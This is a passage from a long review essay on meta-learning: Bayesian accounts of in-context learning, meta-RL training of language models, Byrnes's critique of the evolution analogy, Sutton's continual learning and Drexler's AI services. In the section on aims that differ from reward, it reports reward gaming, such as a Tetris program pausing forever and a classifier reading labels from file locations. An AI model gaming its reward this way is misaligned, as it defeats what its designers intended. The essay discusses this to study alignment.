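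The search also depended heavily on which language model proposed the code. On a scale where 1 is the top reference score, rules from GPT-5.2 scored between 0.65 and 0.69, and those from Claude 4.5 Opus between 0.37 and 0.47. This outer loop relies on human design in a way that DiscoRL's does not, because its proposals come from models trained on large amounts of human writing and code. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) noted a severe lack of comparisons between ways of learning such algorithms, so it isn't yet clear how much of the search people can safely automate.

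## The case that broad training produces the levels by itself

Clune wants machines to search for the parts of a learner that people now design. A rival view holds that much of this search is unnecessary, because one large network trained to predict what comes next in varied enough material will learn to learn as a by-product. It learns to do this because identifying the current task is part of predicting well. Engineers would not have to build an inner loop or add further loops around it, since the network's memory can do what those loops would do. Language models make this view attractive because they can pick up a new task from a few examples in a prompt, even though their makers train them mostly to predict text.

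### Why good prediction requires learning

In *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) worked out the mechanism for networks with a memory, such as the one in RL². Each training round clears the memory, draws a task at random, generates a sequence of observations from it, and adjusts the weights to predict such sequences better. Predictions are scored by log loss, which is $-\log q$ if the network gave probability $q$ to the observation that came next, so confident mistakes produce a large loss.

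Nobody tells the network which task it is facing. Different tasks can produce the same opening observations, and the network must then make the same prediction for all of them. The prediction with the lowest average loss matches how often each observation followed that opening in training, over all tasks together. Writing $x_{1:n}$ for the first $n$ observations, that frequency is

$$P(x_{n+1}\mid x_{1:n})=\sum_T P(T\mid x_{1:n})\,P(x_{n+1}\mid T,x_{1:n}), \qquad P(T\mid x_{1:n})\propto p(T)\,P(x_{1:n}\mid T).$$

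The formula averages the predictions implied by each task $T$, weighting each prediction by the task's probability given the observations so far. Each task's weight starts at its frequency in training, $p(T)$, and grows if the task makes the observations likely. This is Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating on evidence. The network learns during training to produce the answer without working through the sum, and it can then do so with its parameters fixed.

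To predict well, the memory has to keep all the past information that helps predict the future. For flips of a coin with an unknown bias, that is only the numbers of heads and tails, not their order. The memory therefore acts as a belief about the current task. Ortega and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on sequences of ten flips and plotted its memory states, which formed roughly the grid of head and tail counts that the theory predicts.

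The argument extends to rewards. The policy with the highest expected reward over a task distribution is also Bayesian, and it explores exactly as much as the value of the information justifies. But the result describes the minimum of the loss, so it holds for a trained network only if the network can represent the ideal predictor, its memory is large enough, and training finds the minimum, which Ortega and colleagues call a very strong assumption.

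They also argue that this kind of learning can arise even when nobody has divided the data into tasks. A network with a finite memory, reading one endless stream, must return to some memory state again and again. Each stretch between two returns works like a sequence from a new task, because the network starts it in the same state while the source may be in a different one. Training on the stream is therefore meta-training in effect. Ortega and colleagues regard it as an open safety problem that people can't easily control what the network learns to learn.

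### What the training coins determine

A coin example shows how much the ideal predictor depends on its training tasks. Suppose a network trains on coins whose probability of heads is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. After $h$ heads in $n$ flips, the formula then gives a probability of $(h+1)/(n+2)$ that the next flip is heads. After three heads in three flips, that probability is 4/5.

A second network trains only on coins with biases of 0.25 and 0.75, in equal numbers. Suppose 64 coins of each kind are flipped three times each. On average, one of the 0.25 coins and 27 of the 0.75 coins will give three heads. The next flip of these 28 coins will be heads in a fraction $(27 \cdot 0.75 + 0.25)/28$ of cases, or about 0.73. More heads bring the network's prediction closer to 0.75 but can never take it higher, even if the coin lands heads 95% of the time, because no explanation available to the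 network gives heads a probability above 0.75.

The table adds a third network, trained on equal numbers of sequences from both sources. The last two columns give each ideal predictor's extra log loss over 100 flips, in bits, compared with someone who knew the coin's bias from the start.

| Training coins | Probability of heads after three heads | Extra loss, bias 0.75, 75 heads | Extra loss, bias 0.95, 95 heads |
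|---|---|---|---|
| Every bias equally | 0.80 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Only 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.73 | 1.0 | 21.8 |
| Half from each source | 0.77 | 1.7 | 5.2 |

The narrow predictor is the best of the three on its own coins and by far the worst on the unfamiliar one. It can also be confidently wrong, because its odds for the 0.75 coin over the 0.25 coin are $3^{h-t}$, where $h$ and $t$ count heads and tails. A hundred flips of a fair coin often give ten more of one side than the other, and the predictor then favours one of its two coins by about 59,000 to 1, though both are wrong. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) describes the same limit for agents in general, which is that a Bayes-optimal agent acts in a new situation as if it knew the uncertainties involved. The paper therefore proposes changes to meta-training that make agents behave differently where they lack knowledge.

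The mixed predictor is the better example of what broad training can do. It has to infer which source its coin came from as well as the coin's bias. After 95 heads in 100 flips, it gives odds of about 200,000 to 1 that the coin came from the broad source, and it predicts heads with probability 0.94. One would build an extra level to learn which assumptions suit the current problem, but here adding a second kind of data is enough. The mixed predictor's total log loss is never more than one bit higher than that of a predictor trained only on the better source.

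The 0.75 ceiling may not hold exactly for a real network. Ortega and colleagues point out that a network's response to histories that were not in its training data depends on how it generalises. This could make the narrow predictor better or worse, and the Bayesian theory doesn't predict which.

### A test against exact answers

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested the theory on 14 problems for which they could compute the ideal Bayesian agent. Ten required predicting random draws, such as coin flips or numbers from a bell curve. The other four were bandit problems, which required choosing repeatedly between two slot machines. They trained ten LSTMs, a common type of recurrent network, on each problem, with 20 steps per sequence.

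After training, the networks' predictions were almost identical to the ideal agent's, and the networks earned practically the same rewards on the bandits. This held in examples that ran for 30 steps, ten more than the networks had trained on. Networks that started from different random weights behaved differently at first but converged on the same Bayesian behaviour.

Mikulik and colleagues also tested whether the networks reached these answers in the Bayesian way. They trained a translator from each network's memory states to the ideal agent's states. When the ideal agent started from the translated state, it gave the same output as the network. Translation in the other direction sometimes failed, probably because the networks kept details they didn't need. For example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads leave the ideal agent in the same state but could leave a network in two different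 states, so the ideal agent's state doesn't determine which of the two the translator should produce.

The agreement between the networks' states and the ideal agent's is weaker evidence than the agreement between their outputs. Many networks' states could be matched to the ideal agent's about as closely before training as after it, probably because a large random network enters a different memory state for nearly every history.

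The problems were also very small. RL² fell behind the Gittins index on larger bandits, so training toward a Bayesian target doesn't guarantee reaching it. Mikulik and colleagues limit their conclusion to cases where the network can represent the optimal policy and training converges to it.

### In-context learning as an inner loop

Language models are trained in much the same way. They minimise log loss on the next token (a word or part of a word) over a huge range of documents, and each document can count as a task. For example, a reader who has worked out that a document lists English words with their French translations can predict its next line. On this account, examples in a prompt serve the same purpose as the coin flips, and in-context learning is an inner loop that nobody designed. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via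 Meta-Learning*, describe the leading models as implicitly meta-trained on a rich but unknown distribution of tasks. They expect models to approach the Bayesian ideal as they improve, but warn that limited data, imperfect training and unfamiliar inputs can keep them from reaching it.

*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (Wakayama and Suzuki, 2025) extends the theory to mixtures of task types. It divides a model's error into two parts: the model's distance from the ideal Bayesian predictor, and the uncertainty that even the ideal predictor would have. In this setting, uncertainty about the task type vanishes exponentially fast with the number of examples, so the remaining uncertainty depends on how hard the actual task is. The mixed coin predictor is a simple case of this behaviour. The paper's bound on the distance from the ideal predictor covers only a simplified transformer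 that gives equal attention to everything in its input.

Tests on actual language models give partial support. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) showed models the results of flipping biased coins. The models often started with a biased prior but then broadly followed Bayesian updates. The flips influenced them more than an explicit statement of the coin's bias did. Gupta and colleagues attribute most of the errors to poor priors rather than poor updating.

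*BayesBench* (2026) reports less favourable results. It ran 100 flips at each of three biases (0.25, 0.5 and 0.75), asked models to predict the next flip after each one, and took the probability they assigned to heads as their estimate of the bias. The estimates usually moved in the right direction, but small models often stayed too close to 0.5, while larger ones frequently moved much closer to 0 or 1 than the flips justified. After so many flips, a poor prior is an unlikely explanation unless it gave almost no weight to biases near the true one. The question itself may partly explain the extreme estimates, because a model that has learned to answer it by naming the more likely side would seem overconfident on this measure even if it had estimated the bias well.

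### Is it learning, or recognising?

Critics object that in-context learning may not be learning at all. *Learning without training* (2025) describes the dispute and cites Reynolds and McDonell, who argued in 2021 that examples in a prompt help a model retrieve abilities it already acquired in pretraining. However, according to *Prompt-Space Meta-Learning Does Not Transfer Across Users* (2026), theoretical and mechanistic studies show that transformers can carry out learning algorithms, such as gradient descent, while they process a prompt.

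*Context and Diversity Matter* (2025) notes that researchers now distinguish task recognition from task learning. In the coin example, both come from the same rule. The narrow predictor only has to recognise which of two coins it has, whereas the broad one has to estimate a number between 0 and 1. Recognition and learning are then two ends of a scale set by the breadth of the prior, and a language model may be at different points on it for different tasks. This leaves two questions for theory: how varied the training must be before a network learns the broad solution, and whether training on random programs could cover every computable pattern.

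Another coin experiment shows a limit of this kind of learning. Genewein and colleagues trained small networks on coins of every bias, then searched for a short prefix to the input that would make each network an ideal predictor for a narrower target. A prefix of six vectors, tuned by gradient descent, achieved this for a single coin with a bias of 0.2. When the target was equally likely to be a coin with a bias of 0.2 or one with a bias of 0.8, no prefix gave ideal predictions, though adjusting the network's weights could.

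This is because evidence for one of the two coins is evidence against the other, so flips can concentrate the network's belief around one bias but can't split it between two. The theory also implies that no prompt can make an ideal Bayesian predictor behave well on a task that requires something different from every task in its prior. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard to apply to a leading language model, because nobody knows the model's prior well enough to say which tasks are new to it.

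Researchers also disagree about whether to call this meta-learning. Plain text prediction does nothing to ensure the self-rewriting that Schmidhuber requires. Hoppmann and Scholz think that without precise definitions and measures, it remains hard to tell how far the emergent abilities of large models are genuine meta-learning.

Someone building a system may care more about whether explicit meta-learning adds anything to what the model already does. *Prompt-Space Meta-Learning Does Not Transfer Across Users* tried to meta-learn an instruction that would help a model with fixed weights adapt to individual users, and compared this with putting examples from the user in the prompt. According to the paper, one reading of the results is that the explicit method added little. This reading supports the case for broad training, but the paper tested only one way of adding an outer loop.

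### Training language models to learn from their own attempts

Unlike the coin predictors, which receive evidence whatever they do, an agent in an unfamiliar environment has to seek it out, sometimes by making a move that is unlikely to succeed. Human text may teach this less well. Researchers have therefore begun to train language models the way RL² and DeepMind's later, much larger Adaptive Agent were trained, with rewards added up over repeated episodes in the same environment.

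*Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a version called ORBIT. Lin and colleagues trained the open Qwen3 models on five games: Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle, Blackjack, and rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with fixed but hidden habits. The model played each instance of a game three times, with the full record of earlier episodes in its context, and its reward was the number of episodes it won. For each instance, the training algorithm generated four of these three-episode runs and reinforced those that won more episodes than the group's average. To isolate the effect of rewarding several episodes together, Lin and colleagues left out external memory and any instruction to reflect on failures.

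They then tested the models on two games that were not used in training, with 256 instances of each. In Maze, the player sees only the four neighbouring cells and has nine moves to reach the goal. In Mastermind, it has three guesses at a code of three different digits from 1 to 6. There are 120 such codes, so a player will usually fail in the first episode but can carry what it learned into the next two. The main baseline was the same model trained on the same five games with ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded each episode separately. The table shows success rates in the third episode for the model with 8 billion parameters.

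| Training | Maze | Mastermind |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 22% | 27% |
| Reinforcement on single episodes | 45% | 21% |
| ORBIT | 55% | 59% |

ORBIT's success rate rose from one episode to the next in both games, while the baseline's soon levelled off or fell. The contrast was clearest in Mastermind, where ordinary reinforcement learning made the model slightly worse and ORBIT more than doubled its success rate. Mastermind was partly familiar, since both it and Wordle require the player to deduce a hidden sequence from marks for correct symbols and positions. But the baseline had practised Wordle too, so this similarity alone can't explain the gain.

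Ordinary reinforcement produced much of the improvement in Maze and much of the increase in exploration. After failing the first episode, the original model reached 1.6 new states in the second, compared with 4.1 for the baseline and 4.7 for ORBIT. ORBIT still showed some of the hoped-for behaviour. In one maze, it failed twice, summarised both routes in its reasoning, then took a different turn and reached the goal.

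Lin and colleagues also trained versions with 4 billion and 14 billion parameters. Larger models did better, mostly in the later episodes, and the largest matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2, a leading model at the end of 2025, on average across the two games. For this comparison, they reported each model's best checkpoint, chosen by its third-episode success on the test games, which may inflate the results. The figures in the table come from a fixed point at the end of training.

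ORBIT supports the case for broad training in that it has no designed hierarchy. An ordinary transformer reads a plain record of its games, and the inner loop is whatever it learns to do with that record. But the results also weaken the case, because text prediction had not made models of this size very good at learning from their own attempts, and they improved after people added an outer loop with the right reward. GPT-5.2 did as well without ORBIT's training, so a broader or larger-scale process can also produce the skill, though that process may have included something similar. The experiment was also small, with five training games and three episodes per instance, because the models could hold only about 32,000 tokens. They lose what they learn about a game when that context ends.

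Jiang, Jiang and colleagues had earlier tried a similar method, LaMer, on a model with 4 billion parameters in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025). After each failure, the model writes a reflection, and training rewards the reflection if the next attempt goes well. Within three attempts, the model trained with LaMer solved 74% of Minesweeper boards, compared with 55% for the best ordinary reinforcement learning method. On the first attempt it solved fewer, 44% against 52%, as one would expect if the model used that attempt to gather information. Results in a simulated web shop showed the same pattern.

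In a text-based household simulation, LaMer also helped with two kinds of task that were missing from its training. It completed 81% of tasks that involved cooling an object, compared with 58% for ordinary reinforcement learning, and 50% of tasks that involved placing two objects, compared with 36%. Both kinds closely resembled the training tasks, which included heating an object and placing one. The two methods used the same number of attempts, but LaMer took about twice as long to train because its attempts have to run one after another. It worked better when the model kept only its reflections and discarded the record of its moves, which raised success in Minesweeper to 80.5%. Jiang and colleagues suggest that reflections alone give more focused guidance. An ideal Bayesian learner would never do worse with more information, so this learner fell some way short of ideal.

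### A further level inside the context

ORBIT and LaMer repeat the same instance, so they need only one inner loop. *LatentGym* (Mittal, Castellani and colleagues, 2026) introduces games that require a second. In one, the agent has to find a hidden number between 1 and 1,000, and is told "higher" or "lower" after each guess. It plays ten rounds, with the number always drawn from the same small set, which it isn't shown. The agent should narrow down the number within each round, and over the rounds it should also work out the set and guess its members first. Training the weights is then the outermost of three nested levels, and the two faster levels both run in the context.

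Mittal and colleagues first tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, none of them its maker's most capable model. Without a hint to expect a pattern, the models often started every round from scratch. In the ninth round, Claude still began with a binary search, although the answer had always been 592, 781 or 926. A hint helped only partly. In another version of the game, Gemini formed the right belief in Bayesian terms but failed to act on it. Its output correctly placed all nine earlier numbers between 1,461 and 2,278, but it then guessed 5,365.

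They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a reward for the whole sequence of ten rounds. On the games it had trained on, it earned 39% more reward on average than a model trained on single rounds. To find out why, they had one model play the opening rounds and another take over with the record of those rounds. In the number game, the newly trained model gained mainly by using information better. Substituting it for the single-round model in the later rounds added 13% to 30% to the reward for those rounds, while substituting it in the opening rounds added 0.7% to 17%.

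The skill transferred only weakly to new games. Mittal and colleagues trained the model on three of four games and tested it on the fourth, repeating this for each game. Its reward was on average 14% higher than the original model's. In the number game it earned 3.6 over ten rounds, compared with 3.0 for the original model and 7.9 for a model whose training had included that game. It also scored 9% lower in the last round than in the first, so it was not visibly learning from round to round. They did not report how a model trained on single rounds did on unfamiliar games, so some of the 14% may come from better play within each round. Four games are few, and Mittal and colleagues leave for future work whether a wider range would produce a skill that transfers further.

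## Two cases for doing without an outer search

Clune wants people to build an outer loop that finds a general learner, and supporters of broad training expect text prediction to produce one as a by-product. Other researchers see little need for such a search. Some expect people to write a good learning algorithm themselves and let it learn for as long as it runs. Others think a large collection of task-specific systems could do the work people want from general intelligence, so nobody would need a general learner.

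### The genome as source code

Discussions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) often compare its development to human evolution, with an automated search such as gradient descent corresponding to evolution and the trained model to the brain. Steven Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, finds three claims in this comparison. The first is that an outer algorithm searches for an inner one. The second is that the outer algorithm does most of the design work, so people can't say how the result learns. The third is that the inner algorithm is the AGI by itself, able to work out new things after the search has ended. Byrnes thinks AGI could well fit two of these claims but probably not all three, and he prefers a different comparison.

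| Human intelligence | Artificial intelligence |
|---|---|
| The genome | The source code for building and training an agent |
| Learning within a lifetime | Training the agent |
| How an adult thinks and acts | The trained agent |

The table has no row for evolution because engineers fill its role by writing the code. On this view, evolution's success, which Clune relies on, would show that a suitable learning algorithm exists, but not that a search is the way to find one.

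The comparison depends on how little the genome can hold. It contains less than a gigabyte of information, while the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, has more than 100 trillion synapses. From this, Byrnes infers that people learn almost all their knowledge within their lifetimes. After a reader corrected him, he acknowledged that the number of synapses doesn't measure how much information they store, but he thinks the inference holds even under very conservative assumptions.

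Quintin Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, makes a related argument about speed. At two updates a second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation. Even if only a ten-thousandth of what each generation learns passes into culture, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. Pope concludes that how evolution produced human abilities is a very bad guide to what AI training will produce. But he counts an evolutionary update as worth no more than an update to one brain, and a genetic change that helps every later brain learn could be worth far more. The calculation is better evidence that most human abilities come from lifetime learning than that people could easily design the algorithm behind that learning.

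Byrnes argues that automated design makes more sense for image classifiers than for learning algorithms. He says it suits algorithms that run quickly enough for a search to test them many times and are too complicated for people to write. A classifier that recognises trucks meets both conditions, but a learning algorithm can occupy a supercomputer for weeks and rests on a few simple principles, such as the expectation that something seen once will probably turn up again. He also points out that engineers who wanted flapping-wing aircraft studied how animals fly instead of running an evolutionary search over robot designs. One commenter replied that machine learning, unlike aircraft design, has already succeeded through massive automated search. Byrnes granted that such historical comparisons have limits.

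### How much a search can design

Another commenter objected that Byrnes had ignored research in which machines find learning algorithms. One example was a 2021 search by Co-Reyes and colleagues that found temporal-difference learning, a standard way for an agent to improve a prediction by comparing it with its later predictions. Byrnes replied that the search had supplied only a loss function, which he estimated contained at most 104 bits of information, while humans had written the rest of the code, probably many thousands of lines. The researchers had also deliberately made their search space broad enough to include existing algorithms.

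The same commenter cited "The Bitter Lesson", an essay by the reinforcement-learning pioneer Rich Sutton that is a standard reference for people who prefer relying on learning and computing power over human knowledge. Byrnes reads it as a warning against hand-coding facts about the world, such as the value of a chess queen. He notes that its successful examples are all learning algorithms that people wrote.

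He therefore finds it entirely plausible that AGI development will include automated searches over learning rates, numbers of layers and other features of the architecture. He grants that AGI might be only a few such searches away, though he doubts it. But he doesn't expect a search to design the whole learning algorithm while the people running the search have no idea how the algorithm works.

Byrnes's main reason is that the search would be slow. If every candidate has to build up its knowledge of the world from nothing, he expects one trial to last at least weeks or months. Picking the best of 1,000 candidates yields at most $\log_2 1000$, or about 10 bits of information, so ten years of monthly rounds would yield at most about 1,200 bits. Byrnes guesses that the layout of the neocortex's regions takes hundreds or low thousands of bits to specify. A search of that length might find such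 a layout, but it couldn't set the millions of weights in an opaque learning rule.

That limit applies to searches that only select the best candidates. DiscoRL's outer loop differentiates through its agents' updates, which gives it a direction of improvement for every weight in the rule. It can do this after a short run of updates instead of an agent's whole lifetime, although short runs may favour rules that help early over those that help later. Byrnes wrote in 2021 that, as far as he knew, no attempt to find a learning algorithm from scratch had led to state-of-the-art results. DiscoRL's later success weakens that argument. But people designed much of the system around the rule, so DiscoRL falls between the tuning that Byrnes accepts and the search from scratch that he thinks unlikely.

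Byrnes separately argues that algorithms found by searching over a neural network's weights would run slowly. Such a search can find almost any algorithm, but it must build the algorithm from the network's own operations, which are mostly matrix multiplications. A network that needs to sort a list, for example, must imitate sorting in a roundabout way, which Byrnes expects to be orders of magnitude slower than ordinary code. One commenter expected a slowdown of much less than tenfold if the architecture had a well-chosen set of operations. Neither of them measured it. A model that can write and run ordinary programs can also avoid part of the slowdown by using one to sort the list.

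### Learning in the weights or in the memory

Language models are the hardest case for Byrnes's argument, because an automated search has given them both a large store of knowledge and some ability to learn from their context. He says the evolution analogy would be most likely to hold for them, but gives two reasons to doubt that they will lead to AGI.

One reason to do without an outer search concerns incentives. Suppose training rewards a model for answering questions about a biology textbook that it can read. The model can succeed by learning from the book or by already knowing its contents, and the more it knows at the start, the less it gains from learning. Evolution didn't have this problem because the genome is too small to hold the textbook. The other reason is that developers would have to solve the same problem twice, once with gradient descent, which stores knowledge in the weights,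 and once with an unknown algorithm that stores it in the network's temporary activity. Byrnes thinks they would rather keep gradient descent running while people use the system.

Training like ORBIT's partly solves the incentive problem. The secret code in Mastermind is random, so prior knowledge can't replace finding it out. But a three-digit code is very little to learn, and whole unfamiliar subjects are harder to generate at random.

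Byrnes defended a stronger version of his view in the discussion of *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026). He predicts that a language model trained on text without linear algebra, or anything that depends on it, could not build on linear algebra textbooks in its context to answer difficult new questions. The model produces each token by passing its input through a fixed number of layers. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices, and he thinks this chain takes more steps than one pass allows. Notes wouldn't help, because the model would have to make sense of them on the next pass too. A person who studied the same books for weeks would change the connections in her brain, so by the end of the month she might understand a page that she couldn't follow at first.

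A critic in the same discussion replied that later layers can pass information back to earlier ones through the tokens that the model writes. The model could explain a matrix in terms that suit its own early layers, keep the explanation in its memory, and use it to understand the next concept. Reinforcement learning could select for explanations that work. The disagreement is about how many new concepts, each building on the last, a model can learn with fixed weights, and nobody had run the experiment. The critic also questioned whether automating AI research would require concepts as new as linear algebra once was.

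*Prosaic Continual Learning* takes a similarly practical view and predicts that better use of notes and long contexts will make this kind of learning quite useful over 2026 and 2027. In one of its examples, Claude ignored a leftover note about an apple when it was irrelevant, but the model Kimi K2.5 always brought it up.

One reader of Byrnes's draft suggested a position between the two. An outer loop might learn the rule a model uses to change its own weights during use, much as Kirsch's self-referential networks do on a tiny scale. This would satisfy Byrnes's requirement that the weights keep changing. Byrnes replied that he and the reader might not disagree about how plausible such searches are. He would not call them "evolution" as long as people had designed most of the algorithm and could explain why it learns.

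### Aims that differ from the reward

Another problem with an outer search is that it scores only behaviour, so it can't distinguish a learner that aims at the reward from one that aims at something that happened to accompany the reward in training. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but they mostly want things such as food, sex and company, and many use contraception.

The mazes of RL² can illustrate this. Suppose every target in training is red. A learner would get a perfect score by exploring each new maze, remembering where the red object is and returning to it. In a maze with a green target and a red door, it would efficiently learn the way to the door, and a better inner loop would only help it reach the door sooner.

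Designing the learning algorithm by hand doesn't remove the problem, as Byrnes explains in *The technical alignment problem* (last revised in January 2026). He expects a brain-like AGI to have a reward function written by people and a value function that learns to predict how much reward a plan will bring. Outer alignment means the reward function gives high rewards when the system does what its designers intended. Inner alignment means the value function rates plans according to the reward they would actually bring. In one case of outer misalignment, a program learned to survive in Tetris by pausing the game forever. In another, an evolutionary search for image classifiers produced one that inferred the labels from where the images were stored on the disk. Even if the reward function is right, the value function can go wrong, for instance by crediting a reward to the wrong cause.

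People who write the algorithm at least know where the reward enters. *New version of Intro to brain-like-AGI safety* describes a slot in the source code where programmers can put any reward function they want. In the scenario Byrnes considers unlikely, a search produces a single black box that mixes the learning algorithm with the reward calculation, and the programmers wouldn't know what the system was computing as its reward. In 2021 he had no idea which route would make safety easier, but he has since judged that a brain-like AGI from such a search would be worse than one people built directly.

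### A world too large to finish learning

Byrnes wants learning to continue during use because hard problems require new knowledge. Rich Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed reach a similar conclusion, but their reason is the size of the world. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast episode, they say their company, Oak Lab, aims to build agents that learn from their own experience instead of from people. Sutton objects to the term "continual learning" because he thinks all learning is continual.

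Their argument rests on the big world hypothesis. As quoted in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), it holds that in many decision problems the agent is "orders of magnitude smaller than the environment". Javed and Sutton expect this to remain true however fast computing power grows. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) gives a reason that doesn't depend on technology: an agent is part of its world, and the whole must have more capacity than any part. An agent of limited size may be unable to store the best fixed solution, so it should keep adjusting an approximate one to suit its present surroundings.

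A small example shows why adjusting can be better than converging. An agent can store only one number, its prediction of the next observation. The observations are all 0 for a while, then all 10, then 0 again. The best fixed prediction is 5. The agent can instead move its prediction towards each observation by a fraction of the error, called the step size. The table gives the long-run mean squared error.

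| Prediction | World that switches every 100 steps | World that switches every step |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 5 | 25 | 25 |
| Step size 0.1 | 5.3 | 27.7 |
| Step size 0.5 | 1.3 | 44.4 |

In the slowly switching world, the agent that keeps adjusting has about one nineteenth the error of the best fixed prediction. In the fast-switching world, constant adjustment makes the prediction worse, because the agent is always adjusting toward an observation that has just changed. A larger agent would detect the alternation and predict perfectly. How much an agent should keep adjusting therefore depends on its size and its world.

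According to Sequoia Capital, Sutton and Javed also call synthetic data "a big mistake" because they think the world is massively more complex than any simulator or agent. This directly challenges Clune's third pillar, in which machines generate the training environments. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts this objection with the platonic representation hypothesis, which proposes that different networks converge on a shared model of reality as they improve. If the hypothesis is right, a sufficiently good series of generated environments could converge on the process that generates reality, and an agent trained in them should work in the real world without further training.

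An outer loop doesn't have to assume that its environments reproduce the world. They only have to vary enough to produce a learner that can cope with what they leave out. Evolution didn't encode the modern world in the genome, but it produced brains that can learn about it. The big world hypothesis is therefore a good argument against freezing a learner, but a weaker one against using a search to find it. The hypothesis also doesn't imply that the weights must change. An ideal coin predictor keeps learning in its memory while its weights stay fixed. But a memory is usually much smaller than the network it belongs to, so if the hypothesis is right, the memory will probably run out of room sooner.

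Sutton's own methods also include meta-learning. His 1992 paper *Adapting Bias by Gradient Descent* introduced an algorithm called IDBD that learns a separate step size for every weight. For an agent with one weight $w$ that directly predicts an observation $y$, the error is $\delta = y - w$ and the algorithm is

$$\beta \leftarrow \beta + \theta\,\delta\,h, \qquad \alpha = e^{\beta}, \qquad w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,\delta, \qquad h \leftarrow h\,[1-\alpha]^{+} + \alpha\,\delta.$$

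Here $\alpha$ is the step size, $\theta$ is a fixed rate at which the step size changes, and $h$ is a fading record of recent changes to $w$. The bracket equals $1-\alpha$, or zero if that is negative. If the new error has the same sign as the recent changes, those changes were too small, and the step size grows. If the signs differ, the changes were too large, and the step size shrinks. In the world that switches every 100 steps, the errors after each switch all have the same sign, so the step size rises. In the world that switches every step, the errors alternate in sign, so the step size falls. The algorithm finds the better row of the table without being told which world it is in.

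OaK, the architecture Sutton presented in 2025, extends this principle. Every learned weight has its own meta-learned step size, and the agent also creates its own subtasks and learns skills to solve them, so OaK is a skill hierarchy as well. Sutton and Clune therefore disagree less than it first appears, since both want learning to shape how the system learns. In IDBD, however, both loops run during one continuous lifetime, without a collection of training tasks or resets, and people wrote the rule that adjusts the step sizes. Byrnes would readily accept that kind of outer loop. A network with a trillion weights would learn a trillion step sizes, but an engineer could still explain what each of them does.

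Oak Lab aims to build a mind with a trillion parameters that keeps learning, stays coherent and runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses. Sutton considers catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning erases old, "totally curable". Oak Lab has yet to show a system that meets these goals and expectations.

### Many services instead of one learner

Byrnes, Sutton and Javed all want a general learner and disagree with Clune mainly about how to get one. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, questions whether anyone needs one. He proposes thinking of AI as a growing range of services, each performing a kind of task, such as translation. AI research also consists of tasks, so machines can increasingly automate it. The range would eventually include a service that develops new services, and with enough services the collection could do nearly anything people wanted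 at a superhuman level. Drexler calls this comprehensive AI services.

Suppose a hospital acquires a new type of scanner. In Drexler's model, a development service would collect example images, train a program to read them, test it and install it, so no existing program would have to adapt. The development service does the job of $U$ from the first section, which takes a task's data and returns a model for that task. The collection of programs as a whole can handle new tasks even if every program in it is narrow. Drexler equates general intelligence with the general ability to develop new capabilities, and argues that this doesn't require any system to modify itself. He expects strongly self-modifying agents to become less useful as they become easier to build.

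Drexler wants each system to have a narrow task, but its knowledge can extend beyond that task. He holds that broad knowledge of the world can improve translation, and that human-like learning may be essential to developing general intelligence. In his view, the best way to build broad capabilities is to combine well-focused ones, and a single AGI agent would offer no compelling extra value.

This works best where data are plentiful, which is the basis of Ngo's 2020 objection. He agreed that training on specific tasks would go a long way, and expected it to produce superhuman self-driving cars well before more general methods could. He thought that, with the right data, it might automate most of the tasks in medicine, law and mathematics. His counterexample was the chief executive, who sets a company's direction, chooses whom to hire and writes speeches. Each of these tasks depends on the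 industry, the company's size and culture, its competitors, its relations with governments, and how all of them will change over decades, which is more than any simulation could easily include.

Records of real executives' decisions would not provide enough training data. If 10,000 executives each made ten major decisions a year for ten years, that would yield a million decisions, while reinforcement learning often takes billions of steps to master much simpler tasks. Many of the decisions would also take years to show results. Ngo grants that direct training might still succeed with enormous effort, but he expects systems that learned general skills on other, data-rich tasks to succeed first, just as people do the job with brains that evolved for a very different life.

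A supporter of Drexler could divide the executive's job into parts with more data, since many people write speeches and interview candidates. Ngo would reply that each part still depends on the whole company's situation. The supporter can meet this objection only by giving the service that does each part a broad understanding of the world, which brings these services much closer to the general systems they were meant to replace.

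### How the forecasts look in 2026

The industry has largely taken this last course. Most AI systems are now built on general-purpose models, which companies turn into coding assistants or customer-service agents with instructions, tools and some further training. Ngo was right that broad training would be the foundation. Drexler was partly right about what people would build on it, since customers mostly buy bounded services, and developers use AI to help make new ones. But the same model can write a contract and fix a website, without a development service building a separate program for each task.

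Freelance work is a good test of this flexibility because every client wants something different. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real projects that clients had paid freelancers for, and measures how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent passed 2.5% of the projects. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 9, 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 passed 41.3% at high effort, compared with about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

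Models that weren't built specifically for any of these projects went from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months. This is strong evidence against the idea that varied work needs a separate system for each task, but weaker evidence about learning. We can't tell from the score whether a model worked out something new during a project or had trained on thousands of similar ones, which would be closer to the task-based end of Ngo's spectrum. Freelance projects also have a brief and an end date, so they don't test whether a system could run a company for five years, Ngo's example of a job with too little data.

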